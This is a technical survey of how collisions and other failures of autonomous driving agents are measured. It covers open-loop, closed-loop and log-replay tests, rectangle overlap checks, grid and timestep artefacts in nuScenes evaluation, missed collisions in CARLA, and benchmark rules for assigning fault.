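# Collision and failure measures for autonomous driving agents

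## Driving agents, their test runs and three kinds of failure measure

A driving agent is a computer program that controls a road vehicle. Researchers judge agents largely by their failures, measuring how often the vehicle hits something, how close it comes to doing so, how often it leaves the road or stops and never restarts, and how strongly the agent tends towards actions that end in a crash. They usually compute these measures from a test run in a simulator or a record of real traffic. A collision rate depends on the driving, but also on how the test treats other vehicles and on several decisions about what to count.

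### What a policy takes in and puts out

Every driving agent contains a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. The observation is the data the policy receives at one moment. The ego vehicle is the vehicle the policy drives in a test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists these inputs: camera images, laser and radar readings, the ego vehicle's own speed, detailed maps, route commands and instructions in plain language. Outputs range from direct steering and throttle commands to a planned path, which a separate controller follows. Most recent research systems output a planned path.

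For example, *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles. The observation is a table of 25 numbers, with one row for the ego vehicle and one for each of the four closest vehicles ahead. Each row records whether the vehicle is present, its two position coordinates and its two velocity components. The table omits vehicles behind the ego vehicle, so the policy may cut in front of one without having observed it. The policy returns a probability for each of five actions: LEFT, RIGHT, FASTER, SLOWER and IDLE. The notation π(LEFT | o) = 0.3 means that, given the observation o a hundred times, the policy would start a lane change to the left about thirty times.

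*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes driving policies trained for the Estonian city of Tartu. Each policy receives the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects and the positions of 200 pieces of road. Ten times a second, it selects one of 13 steering angles and one of 7 accelerations.

### How training produces a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. Each training example pairs an observation with the action the driver took, and training adjusts the network to give the recorded actions a high probability, usually by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs. Guan and colleagues still consider this the dominant method. Its known weakness is drift. Human drivers seldom stray far from a sensible line, so their records contain few examples of getting back to one. A policy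 that wanders slightly off the line enters situations that are rare in its training data, makes a larger error there, and may end up off its route or in a collision.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards instead of being given the correct actions. It drives in a simulator that advances in short timesteps, often of a tenth of a second. A run from start to finish is called an episode. After each timestep the simulator returns a reward, which is a single number, and training makes the actions that led to a higher total reward more probable. The reward can be very sparse. For example, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

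When a reward includes terms besides a collision penalty, an agent can trade crashes for gains elsewhere. Rachum and colleagues use a reward that subtracts 1 for a collision and adds up to 0.4 per timestep for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. Their agent first learned to slow down and keep right. Later in training it sped up and crashed more often, because the gain from speed outweighed the penalties. Those crashes result from the reward itself, so more training on the same reward probably would not remove them.

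Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy also drive the other vehicles, so the traffic improves along with the learner. Sisask and colleagues place 32 vehicles at a time in a 200 by 200 metre square and run episodes of 20 to 40 seconds. They draw a separate collision penalty for each vehicle, so the drivers range from extremely averse to contact to nearly indifferent to it. They trained two policies, one on 57 years' worth of driving and the other on 630. This training uses no human data, and Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy trained only to arrive safely may learn to do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They therefore fitted a small imitation policy to 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it. In tests against recorded human traffic, the share of runs in which the ego vehicle caused a collision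 fell from 2.1% to 0.7%.

### What a record of driving contains

A rollout is one recorded run of a policy in a simulator, from start to finish or crash. A log is the same kind of record from real traffic. Both typically record each road user's position, heading, speed, length and width at every timestep, and both come with a map. The scenarios in Zhang, Peng and colleagues' *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) are typical in length. Each lasts nine seconds at ten frames a second (91 frames), with the first second used as history and the other eight for the test.

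Such a record is enough to work out where each vehicle's outline was at each moment, whether two outlines touched, how far apart they were and how fast they were closing. It does not contain the actions that the policy nearly took. Finding those requires the policy itself, and a log of human driving has no policy to query.

### What a collision means in each kind of test

A single manoeuvre, with invented figures, can be used to compare the different tests. The ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s in the right-hand lane of a motorway. Another car drives at the same speed in the lane to its left, half a car's length ahead, with 1.7 metres between the sides of the two. The ego vehicle starts to move left at 1 m/s into the space that the other car occupies. If nobody reacts, they touch 1.7 seconds later. Sisask and colleagues found this kind of error in 11% of the 56 failures they examined from their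 policies in one simulator. In those cases, the ego vehicle had moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle had then hit it from the side or from behind.

An open-loop test scores a policy's plans without driving them. The policy receives the recorded data for one moment and plans a path a few seconds long. A scoring program compares that path with the recorded positions of the other vehicles and counts any overlap as a collision. The plan to drift left would count as a collision because it overlaps with the neighbouring car. But the next plan starts from wherever the human driver was, safely in the right-hand lane, so errors never build up, as Li, Yu and colleagues noted in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They also showed that an open-loop collision rate may have little to do with camera input. A small network that received only the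 ego vehicle's own motion and a driving command, without camera images, had an average collision rate of 0.37%, the same as a version of UniAD, a full camera-based system. Nearly three quarters of the recordings in their dataset, nuScenes, showed driving straight ahead, which explains much of this result.

In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what it observes next. If the ego vehicle drifts left towards another car, the next observation shows that car closer, and the policy can still correct the drift. Real driving works the same way, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites safety as the reason these tests are run in simulators.

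Open-loop and closed-loop test results agree only loosely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores from NAVSIM, which scores a planned path against recorded traffic, with scores from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree fully and 0 when they are unrelated. The open-loop collision score had a correlation of 0.45 with the closed-loop driving score, while a combined open-loop score had a correlation of 0.90. In a separate set of seven systems, the older open-loop measure, distance from the human's path, had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score. The 0.45 is a rough figure because it comes from eight systems whose collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, but it gives little support for inferring closed-loop safety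 from an open-loop collision score.

Log replay falls between the two. The policy drives the ego vehicle, as in any closed-loop test, but in the set-up that *DriveMLP* (2026) describes, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. In the example, the neighbouring car holds its course and the two collide. The collision is evidence that the ego vehicle moved into occupied space, but much weaker evidence that a crash would have happened on a road, where the other driver might have swerved. A replayed car may also run into the ego vehicle from behind merely because the ego vehicle braked earlier than the human driver did.

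Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, for instance by changing lanes or taking another turn, while the other vehicles replay theirs. At least one collision occurred in 83.46% of 2,636 scenarios. They had selected those scenarios for conflict, so the figure does not estimate how often replay produces a false collision in ordinary testing, but it does show that a reasonable departure from the log can cause one. The results of Cornelisse and colleagues are closer to ordinary testing. Their imitation-trained policy collided in 4.4% of replayed scenarios and was at fault in only 1.6%, according to a rule they took from NAVSIM.

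The obvious fix is to let the other vehicles react. They often follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration to keep a safe gap from the one in front. In the version that Cornelisse and colleagues use, vehicles steer along the centre of the lane, so the neighbouring car in the example, which is slightly ahead, would still drive exactly as in log replay. Reactive traffic also changes which planners score well. *CaRL* (2025) reports that one imitation-trained planner scored 90 with replayed traffic and 83 with reactive traffic on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that traffic following the Intelligent Driver Model may instead give an unfair advantage to a planner that uses the same model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces these vehicles with learned models of other drivers, whose realism also has to be checked.

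A policy's collision rate depends on the test, so the two should be reported together. The plain self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues collided in 1.0% of cases when driving among copies of itself and in 2.7% when driving among replayed human drivers.

### Outcome, proximity and policy measures

Outcome measures record what happened in a run, such as a collision, its severity, or a red light passed. They are the closest to what people care about, but they have few events to count once policies become good. For example, a collision rate of 0.7% over the 10,000 scenarios that Cornelisse and colleagues used is about 70 collisions.

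Proximity measures record how close a collision came, whether or not one occurred. One such measure is the smallest distance between two vehicles. Another is time to collision, the time until they would touch if both kept their present motion. In the example, it is 1.7 seconds at the start of the drift. Because every encounter yields a value, far fewer runs provide no useful information.

Policy measures don't require a test run. The evaluator gives the policy a fixed set of observations and records how probable a given action is. Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a policy a single number, with a larger number for a stronger tendency. For the lane change, m(π) could be the average of π(LEFT | o) over observations in which a car occupies the left-hand gap, perhaps taken from moments just before known crashes. Because no simulator runs, neither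 the other drivers nor chance can affect the result. However, the result depends on the choice of observations, and a high value does not establish that a crash would follow.

Suppose the policy gives LEFT a probability of 0.3 just before the drift, and the ego vehicle does go left. The measures would then record the following, depending on the other car:

| Measure | Other car repeats its recorded motion | Other driver steers away in time |
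|---|---|---|
| Outcome: collisions | 1 | 0 |
| Proximity: smallest distance | 0 m | 0.4 m |
| Policy: π(LEFT \| o) before the drift | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The ego vehicle's error is the same in both columns. On a collision count alone, the second run is a clean one.

### Failures that are not collisions

A policy can also keep its collision count low by driving badly in some other way, so most benchmarks count further failures.

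Leaving the road means crossing the edge of the drivable surface. Collision counts of the time did not include it, although reducing collisions can make it more frequent. UniAD has an optional last step that bends the planned path away from other vehicles. When Li and colleagues switched it on, the average collision rate fell from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the rate at which paths crossed the road boundary rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

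A vehicle counts as stuck if it stops for good or runs out of time. Sisask and colleagues describe a typical case in which the car driven by their policy pulls out to pass another vehicle and meets an oncoming one, and the two facing vehicles brake and stay there. Excessive caution can also have milder effects. Of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues compared, SafeDrive had the best open-loop collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which they attribute to penalties for slowness and timeouts.

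Leaving the route means driving competently to the wrong place, for example by taking the wrong exit at a junction. In the CARLA simulator, the two policies of Sisask and colleagues left the route in 45% of scenarios and became blocked in 17%. One of them collided about as rarely as Gigaflow, an earlier and much larger self-play policy, but its overall driving scores were between 17 and 29 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow.

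Simulators can define running a red light differently. The training simulator used by Sisask and colleagues penalised a vehicle for touching the stop line on red, while CARLA also penalised one that had passed the line but had not yet fully entered the junction. They inspected 110 violations and estimated that in about 84% of them, the vehicle had already crossed the line when the light changed.

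## Deciding when two road users have collided

Every collision count depends on a simple geometric test that a program applies to each pair of road users at each timestep. Published collision rates for learned driving policies have varied a good deal with how researchers implemented this test.

### The overlap test

The program represents each vehicle as a rectangle, seen from above and aligned with the vehicle's heading. A cruder method treats the ego vehicle as a single point. *Differentiable Raycasting for Self-supervised Occupancy Forecasting* (2022) reports collision rates for nuScenes under both methods. The point collision rate counts planned positions that fall inside another road user's rectangle, and the box collision rate counts ego rectangles that intersect one. If the point is the centre of a car 1.8 metres wide, the point method misses any side contact where the overlap is less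 than 0.9 metres.

The standard tool for testing whether two rectangles overlap is the Separating Axis Theorem. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) states that two convex shapes are apart if and only if their projections onto some axis do not overlap. Only axes perpendicular to an edge need checking. A rectangle has two of these, one along its length and one across it, so a pair of rectangles needs four checks. Checking only for corners inside the other rectangle can miss a collision, because two rectangles can cross without either having a corner inside the other.

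*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives the formulas, which come to the following when written with angles. On a given axis, a rectangle with half-length l and half-width w extends a distance ρ to either side of its centre:

ρ = l·|cos θ| + w·|sin θ|

Here θ is the angle between the vehicle's heading and the axis. The overlap margin h on that axis is:

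h = ρ(ego) + ρ(other) − d

where d is the distance between the two centres, measured along the axis. If h is negative on any axis, the vehicles are apart. If it is positive on all four, they overlap.

Suppose that every car is 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The ego vehicle is pulling out to the left around a stopped car and has turned 30° away from the direction of the road. The stopped car's centre is 4.0 metres further along the road than the ego vehicle's and 1.6 metres to the right. A third car is in the left-hand lane, with its centre 2.4 metres further along the road than the ego vehicle's and 2.4 metres to the left. Both other cars point straight along the road.

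Take the axis across the road and the car in the left-hand lane. The ego vehicle extends 2.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.866 = 1.98 metres from its centre, the other car extends 0.9 metres, and the centres are 2.4 metres apart. The margin is therefore 1.98 + 0.9 − 2.4 = 0.48 metres. The other margins follow in the same way:

| Axis | Margin with the car in the left lane | Margin with the stopped car |
|---|---|---|
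| Along the road | 2.53 m | 0.93 m |
| Across the road | 0.48 m | 1.28 m |
| Along the ego vehicle | 1.65 m | 2.26 m |
| Across the ego vehicle | 2.00 m | −0.51 m |
| Result | Collision | No collision |

The ego vehicle has hit the car on its left and cleared the stopped car by half a metre. A program that checked for overlap only along and across the road would have reported two collisions.

### Counting a long contact once

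The program repeats the test on every frame. At ten frames a second, a scrape that lasts 0.8 seconds produces about eight frames in which the two road users overlap, and a program that counts each of these frames as a collision reports about eight collisions. A slow scrape would then count for more than a short, violent crash.

To avoid counting one collision several times, an evaluation can merge consecutive frames in which the same two road users overlap and date the collision to the first frame. Zhang and colleagues count a repeated overlap between the same two vehicles only at its first step. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), which tests how policies react to sudden hazards, likewise considers only the first contact with each road user.

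Merging frames of contact into collisions can give a count that is too high or too low. Small errors in recorded positions may separate two touching rectangles for a single frame, which splits one collision into two unless the program tolerates a short gap. But counting only the first contact for each pair misses a real second impact, for example when the ego vehicle hits a car, bounces off and hits it again. A test that ends the run at the first contact avoids both problems, but it doesn't record what would have happened next.

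### Contacts between two checks

Planned paths in nuScenes have one position every half second, or six over three seconds. A vehicle 4.8 metres long travelling at 15 m/s moves 7.5 metres between positions, so its rectangle leaves 2.7 metres of road unchecked. A pedestrian whose box is 0.5 metres across can stand in that gap, and the vehicle then drives through them without a recorded collision. For a pedestrian at a random point along the path, the chance of this is 1 − (4.8 + 0.5) / 7.5, or about 29%.

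Below about 10.6 m/s, the same vehicle cannot pass through a pedestrian standing squarely in its path without a check detecting the overlap. The checks can still miss the vehicle clipping someone who is walking across, because an overlap shorter than half a second may begin and end between checks.

The fix is to interpolate extra positions between the planned ones and test those too. At 100 checks a second, the rate Theodoridis and colleagues use, the vehicle moves only 15 centimetres between checks. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, taken at 7 m/s, a straight line between planned positions runs at most about 8 centimetres inside the true curve. If other road users' recorded positions are just as far apart, they need interpolating too.

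### Coarse grids in nuScenes

Evaluation code for nuScenes commonly drew the other road users onto an occupancy map instead of comparing rectangles directly. The map is a grid of squares seen from above, each either occupied or free, and the code checked whether the ego vehicle covered an occupied square. The squares were usually 0.5 metres wide. A bollard 0.2 metres wide that straddles the line between two squares can fill both and appear as an obstacle one metre wide. If the code fills a square only when an object covers its centre, the same bollard may be missing from the map.

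Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, measured the effect by scoring the recorded human drives. The recording car never hit anything, so any collision detected in these drives is false. With 0.5-metre squares, 2.0% of the samples in the validation set, the part of the data kept for scoring, were scored as collisions. With 0.6-metre squares, the rate was 3.0% in the validation set and 4.8% in the training set. In one example they illustrate, the false collision disappears with 0.1-metre squares.

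An error of 2% matters here because the differences between planners are much smaller. Zhai and colleagues built a small network that received no camera images, and its average collision rate was 0.19%, against 0.14% for the best camera-based system in their comparison. They estimated that this gap amounts to two or three of the 4,819 samples, whereas 2% of the samples is about 96.

Zhai and colleagues also used the grid in training. To lower the collision rate, they halved the training penalty for any planned position that fell in the same 0.5-metre square as the human driver's. They showed the fault and the benefit of a finer grid but did not propose a new definition.

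### A fixed heading and a diluted collision

Li and colleagues adopted the 0.1-metre grid and corrected two further errors. Planners usually output positions without headings, and the evaluation code assumed that the ego vehicle kept its initial heading throughout. In the worked case, an ego rectangle that still points along the road clears the car on the left by 0.6 metres, although the ego vehicle really hits it, and overlaps the stopped car that the ego vehicle really misses. Li and colleagues illustrate both missed and false collisions for turning vehicles. They correct the assumption by estimating the heading from the direction between successive planned positions. This should work well at normal speeds, but it is less reliable for a vehicle that is barely moving, since the direction between two positions a few centimetres apart is a poor guide to where the vehicle points.

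Their other correction concerns averaging. Let I be 1 for each planned position that overlaps another road user and 0 for the rest, and let N be the number of positions up to time t. The older definition for one sample was:

CR(t) = (I₁ + … + I_N) / N

A plan that hits a car only at the last of its six positions therefore scored a sixth of a collision. This treats the six positions as independent, although a car that has crashed after one second does not drive on unharmed. Li and colleagues changed the definition to:

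CR(t) = 1 if I₁ + … + I_N > 0, and 0 otherwise

Papers usually report the collision rate at one, two and three seconds and average the three figures. Under the corrected definition, a plan that collides within the first second counts in all three figures, so the average gives it three times the weight of a plan that collides only in the last second.

Results for VAD, a camera-based planner, suggest how much these corrections matter. Its average collision rate was 0.14% in the table that Zhai and colleagues compiled from earlier work and 0.33% in Li and colleagues' table. The distances from the human driver's path are identical in the two tables, so the plans were almost certainly the same. The collision rate fell from 0.07% to 0.04% at one second and rose from 0.24% to 0.67% at three seconds. This roughly fits a finer grid removing some false collisions and the new definition no longer diluting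 real ones, though Li and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

The choice of samples may also have contributed. A nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds, so a plan made in the last three seconds has no complete human path to compare with. Li and colleagues dropped these samples, leaving 5,119 of 6,019. Some earlier evaluations kept whatever part of the path existed. ST-P3, an early planner that often serves as a baseline, mistakenly filled in the missing part with positions from other recordings.

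When Li and colleagues gave VAD a speed input of 100 m/s, its planned paths were on average 208 metres from the human driver's, yet its collision rate was only 9.38%. They marked the collision rate as imprecise because the car may have left the mapped area around its starting point. Since an empty grid beyond that area doesn't show that the road is empty, a program should report such plans separately.

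### Which definition newer papers use

Researchers have only partly adopted the corrections. *SparseDrive* (2024) estimates the heading from the planned path and checks whether the rectangles overlap, without using a grid. It also rescores the released versions of earlier systems so that all its comparisons use the same method. *DriveMamba* (2026) does the same, and *PrismAD* (2026) uses *SparseDrive*'s settings.

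Other recent papers still use the older protocols, named after ST-P3 and UniAD. *ExploreVLA* (2026) reports results under both, and *DriveWLA* (2026) uses UniAD's. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports separate figures under the UniAD metric and the metric of Li and colleagues, and warns that the two sets are not comparable. A nuScenes collision rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names its protocol.

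Even the two older protocols give different collision rates for the same model. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (Yang, 2026) lists UniAD's average collision rate as 0.12% under the ST-P3 protocol and 0.31% under UniAD's own protocol. The ST-P3 figure is probably lower because that protocol averages over all positions up to a given time, while UniAD's takes the position at that time, when errors have had longer to grow.

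This difference has distorted at least one published comparison. Zhai and colleagues list collision rates that match figures Yang reports under two different protocols: 0.31% for UniAD and 0.14% for VAD. Side by side, these figures suggest that VAD has fewer than half as many collisions. Under the ST-P3 protocol, UniAD has 0.12% and VAD 0.14%, so VAD's apparent advantage disappears.

Leaving the road still needs a separate count. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a count of contacts between the ego rectangle and the edge of the mapped road, and reports an average of 1.92% for VAD. On a similar measure from Li and colleagues, VAD's rate was between 2.47% and 3.82%, depending on how much information it received about its own motion. Evidently, reports of road-edge counts also need to name the protocol used.

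### Shapes that do not fit the object

An exact test can still give a wrong answer if the shapes are wrong. Real cars have rounded corners, and a plain rectangle sticks out about 0.2 metres beyond a corner with a radius of 0.5 metres, so the test can report a close pass as a collision. Zhang and colleagues use boxes with rounded corners and report a collision when the signed distance between two boxes is negative, meaning that they overlap. A rectangle fitted to a car's body can also miss a collision, because it leaves out the mirrors.

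People are harder to represent because their outline changes as they walk. Theodoridis and colleagues give each simulated pedestrian one box that encloses the whole walking cycle. The box always contains both legs, but it is larger than the person for much of each stride, so the simulator records some contacts too early. Fixed objects can have inaccurate boxes too, as the Tartu self-play study found with light poles in CARLA.

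Human and automatic labelling can also produce boxes that overlap although nothing has collided, as when two people walk arm in arm. This is probably why Zhang and colleagues leave out pairs of pedestrians, and pairs of a pedestrian and a cyclist, when they count collisions among the other road users. If the ego vehicle overlaps a parked car in the first frame, the policy cannot yet have caused a collision, so the evaluator should inspect the boxes before counting one.

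Some programs simplify a road user's shape for one measure but not another. Zhang and colleagues' collision test uses the full box, but their off-road test checks only the centre of each vehicle, so a car with two wheels on the pavement can pass it.

### Collisions that a simulator does not report

Simulators have their own collision detectors, and researchers have generally trusted them. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looks for crashes that CARLA's detector fails to report. It uses fuzzing, which runs many slightly altered test cases. The fuzzing starts from staged crashes that CARLA does detect, such as a car at 20 m/s hitting the back of one at 10 m/s. Other staged crashes involve lane changes, junctions, bicycles and pedestrians.

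Starting from each crash, the program varies the ego vehicle's speed, its direction and the distance at which it changes course, one at a time in small steps. After each run, it records a missed collision if the three-dimensional boxes of the two road users overlap by more than a set amount but the detector has reported nothing. It moves on after enough runs without contact.

In 36 hours with CARLA 0.9.13, this search found 473 missed collisions of ten types. DriveFuzz, an earlier tool that starts from runs without a crash, found 12 missed collisions of three types when Fu and colleagues added the same box check to it. CARLA's developers confirmed all the missed collisions, and one received a CVE number, a public identifier for security flaws. Fu and colleagues tested only CARLA. They excluded LGSVL, the main alternative with a realistic 3D environment, because its active development had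 stopped in 2022.

The detector tended to miss glancing contacts more often than direct ones. With a pedestrian crossing the road, it missed about 3% of collisions when the car drove straight ahead and about 40% at the sharpest angle to one side. When the car ran into another car ahead, the detector missed none of the collisions that began from 2 to 3 metres away and 35% of those that began from 6 to 7 metres away.

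These percentages come from a search designed to find missed collisions, so they do not estimate how many an ordinary test would miss. DriveFuzz is closer to ordinary testing, but Fu and colleagues give inconsistent figures for it: less than 0.03% in their introduction and 1% to 3% for each type in their results.

Box overlap is also an imperfect test, because a box may extend past the bodywork. For six of the ten types, the only outcome was a light graze, and in some of those cases the boxes may have touched when the vehicles did not. The other four types include runs that were plainly collisions, in which the car knocked over a pedestrian or bicycle, or sent a bicycle flying.

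### Near approaches counted as collisions

Some studies count a collision before the vehicle touches anything. Ahn, Kim and Park (*Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning*, 2022) tested an imitation-trained policy and two hand-designed planners on a real car in parking lots. Whenever the car came within 0.5 metres of an obstacle it was heading for, they stopped it, counted a collision and restarted it from the nearest point on the route. Each method covered 5,180 metres. The learned policy had no such stops, while the two planners had "collision rates" of 1.43 and 1.47 per 100 metres, or roughly 75 stops each.

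The rule makes sense for a real car because it avoids crashing the car 150 times, but its results should be reported separately from counts of actual contact. At its top speed of 2.2 m/s, the car would cover half a metre in 0.23 seconds, so a collision was probably close to certain. At its lowest speed of 0.5 m/s, it would take one second, and the planner might still have steered clear. Because the car always stopped, the experiment cannot distinguish cases that would have ended in a collision from those the planner would have avoided.

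### Checks to run first

An evaluator can find most of these faults before scoring any policy.

- Score the recorded human drive with the same program. If the recording contains no crash, every reported collision is a fault in the measurement. This is how Zhai and colleagues exposed the nuScenes grid, and it needs no trained policy.
- Plant some collisions on purpose, because a clean human drive reveals only false collisions and not missed ones. Good candidates are a pedestrian halfway between two checks, a turning car that clips its neighbour, and a glancing contact with a bicycle.
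- Halve the timestep and the grid size, then score the same runs again. If the count changes noticeably, the original settings were too coarse.
- In a simulator, compare the built-in detector with a separate box test and watch the runs on which they disagree.
- Score a plan that carries straight on at the current speed. Li and colleagues did this on nuScenes and got an average collision rate of 1.08%, while VAD had 1.09% when it received no information about its own motion. If a trained planner cannot beat such a plan, its collision rate says very little about how well it avoids other vehicles.

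## Deciding which collisions count against the agent

An overlap test can show that two road users touched, but not whether the policy caused the contact. Most benchmarks therefore apply a further rule to decide which collisions count against the ego vehicle. These rules differ enough that the same collision can count in one benchmark but not in another.

### Blameless collisions in log replay

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s with another car 12 metres behind it at the same speed. In the recording, the human driver kept to 15 m/s. The policy instead slows to 10 m/s over two seconds because a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The gap shrinks by 5 metres during the braking and by 5 metres in each second after it, so the replayed car hits the back of the ego vehicle 3.4 seconds after the braking began. A real driver would have needed only to brake gently. A raw collision count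 includes this crash as a failure of the policy, although slowing down was cautious and probably correct.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give this lack of reaction as their reason for penalising only at-fault collisions.

Reactive traffic reduces the problem but does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues describe a merge in which the automated vehicle follows a fixed path and joins a main road earlier than it did in the recording, while a learned traffic model controls the car behind. With TrajTok, that car braked in time. With CATK it braked too little and collided, and with CTG it stayed close to its recorded path and collided. The automated vehicle drove identically in all three runs, so a raw count would have recorded two collisions or none depending on which traffic models the evaluator used.

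### The nuPlan and NAVSIM rule

The rule in nuPlan penalises a planner only where the ego vehicle could be responsible. According to *Towards learning-based planning*, this covers collisions with stopped road users, with road users in front, and with those in an adjacent lane during a lane change. NAVSIM uses nearly the same rule. Theodoridis and colleagues set it out as a sequence of classes in which the first match decides, and without their own changes it comes to this:

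1. Is the ego vehicle stopped? If so, it is not at fault.
2. Is the other road user stopped, or is it a fixed object? If so, the ego vehicle is at fault.
3. Is the other road user behind the ego vehicle? If so, the ego vehicle is not at fault.
4. Does the front edge of the ego vehicle touch the other road user? If so, the ego vehicle is at fault.
5. Any remaining contact is at the side. The ego vehicle is at fault only if it was leaving its lane or the road.

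The order in which the criteria are applied matters. *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training driving policies by reinforcement learning, lists the same criteria without an order. Under these criteria, a collision with a stopped vehicle is always the ego vehicle's fault, but a stopped ego vehicle is never at fault. If the ego vehicle and another car are both stationary and their boxes overlap, perhaps because of a labelling error, both rules apply and contradict each other.

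Published rules differ most on side contacts. In NAVSIM, Dauner and colleagues count a side contact when the ego vehicle is in an intersection or in more than one lane. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of rare driving situations, counts one when the ego vehicle is outside the drivable area or spans several lanes, and does not mention intersections. A car that is hit in the side by cross traffic while crossing an intersection within its lane is therefore at fault under NAVSIM's wording but not under *nuReasoning*'s. *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023) uses a stricter rule for its nuPlan tests and counts every front or side contact.

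A program also has to decide whether the vehicle is leaving its lane. Theodoridis and colleagues check which lanes contain the four corners of the ego vehicle's rectangle. They treat the vehicle as occupying more than one lane if at least two lanes contain a corner and no single lane contains all four. This check needs a map, and one of their two datasets has none, so on that dataset they never count a side contact with a vehicle. Counting all such contacts would change at most one of 12,540 predictions for each model, because the test on that dataset places hazards directly in the vehicle's path.

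### Finding where the contact was

Step 3 usually relies on an angle. Theodoridis and colleagues measure the angle between the ego vehicle's heading and a line from its rear axle to the centre of the other road user, and treat anything beyond 150° as behind. The software toolkit L5Kit instead measures how much of each of the ego vehicle's four sides lies inside the other vehicle's box and names the collision after the side with the longest overlap, according to Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*.

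The longest-overlap method can misclassify a collision that is detected late. Suppose the right front corner of the ego vehicle hits the back of a slower car, and the two overlap by 0.3 metres across the road. At first touch, only the front edge is in contact. If the closing speed is 10 m/s and the program checks ten times a second, the boxes may overlap by up to a metre along the road by the time it detects the collision. With a metre of overlap on the right side and only 0.3 metres on the front edge, the method classifies the frontal collision as a side collision, which most rules don't count against the agent if the ego vehicle was in its lane. Theodoridis and colleagues avoid this by calculating the exact moment of first touch and classifying the contact at that moment.

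### How later benchmarks changed the thresholds

The thresholds of 0.05 m/s for "stopped" and 150° for "behind" are also used outside research benchmarks. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* lists both as defaults in the evaluation code for Autoware, an open-source driving system. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents BehaviorBench, which tests planners against several kinds of traffic and uses different thresholds. ReactSim-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, evaluates traffic models, so it applies the rule to the other vehicles instead of the ego vehicle.

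| Rule | Stopped | Behind | Side contact with a vehicle | Side contact with a pedestrian or cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, Dauner and colleagues | "Stationary", no figure given | No figure given | At fault in an intersection or in several lanes | Same as for a vehicle |
| BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues | Below 0.1 m/s | In a rear sector of 30° | At fault during a lane change | Always at fault |
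| ReactSim-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | 0.05 m/s | Beyond 150° | At fault if the judged vehicle is off the road | Does not arise: both parties are vehicles |
| ReactBench-AD, Theodoridis and colleagues | 0.05 m/s or less | Beyond 150° | At fault in several lanes or off the road | At fault if the ego vehicle is moving |

BehaviorBench also treats a contact as frontal only if the other road user is within a 60° cone ahead and the gap is closing at more than 0.5 m/s. It counts a lane change only if the ego vehicle overlaps at least two lane lines and has drifted more than 0.3 metres sideways relative to its heading. Distelzweig and colleagues require both the overlap and the drift because a vehicle on a curved or narrow road may overlap a line without changing lanes.

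The benchmark's description of at-fault collisions is not fully consistent. In one sentence, the ego vehicle is never at fault when it is hit from behind, but in another sentence and the summary table, it is at fault if it was changing lanes. The rules also conflict when a cyclist rides into an ego vehicle waiting at a red light, because contacts with pedestrians and cyclists are always at fault but a stopped ego vehicle is exempt. Anyone reproducing the benchmark would have to settle both points from the code.

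Theodoridis and colleagues made two other changes to NAVSIM's rule. Contact at the rear no longer exempts a reversing ego vehicle from fault, and a collision with a fixed object now carries the same penalty as any other collision.

### Three contacts with disputed verdicts

Suppose the ego vehicle is edging forward in a queue at 0.08 m/s and touches the stopped car ahead. ReactBench-AD classifies the ego vehicle as moving, because its speed is above the 0.05 m/s threshold, and counts it as at fault because it hit a stopped vehicle. BehaviorBench classifies it as stationary, and under its rules a stationary ego vehicle is never at fault.

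In another case, the ego vehicle is driving along its lane at 3 m/s when a car edging out of a parking bay at 0.08 m/s touches its side. BehaviorBench treats the other car as stationary and the ego vehicle as at fault. ReactBench-AD treats the other car as moving and does not count the collision, because the contact is at the side of an ego vehicle that is keeping to its lane. BehaviorBench's higher speed threshold makes it the stricter benchmark here, although it was the more lenient one in the queue.

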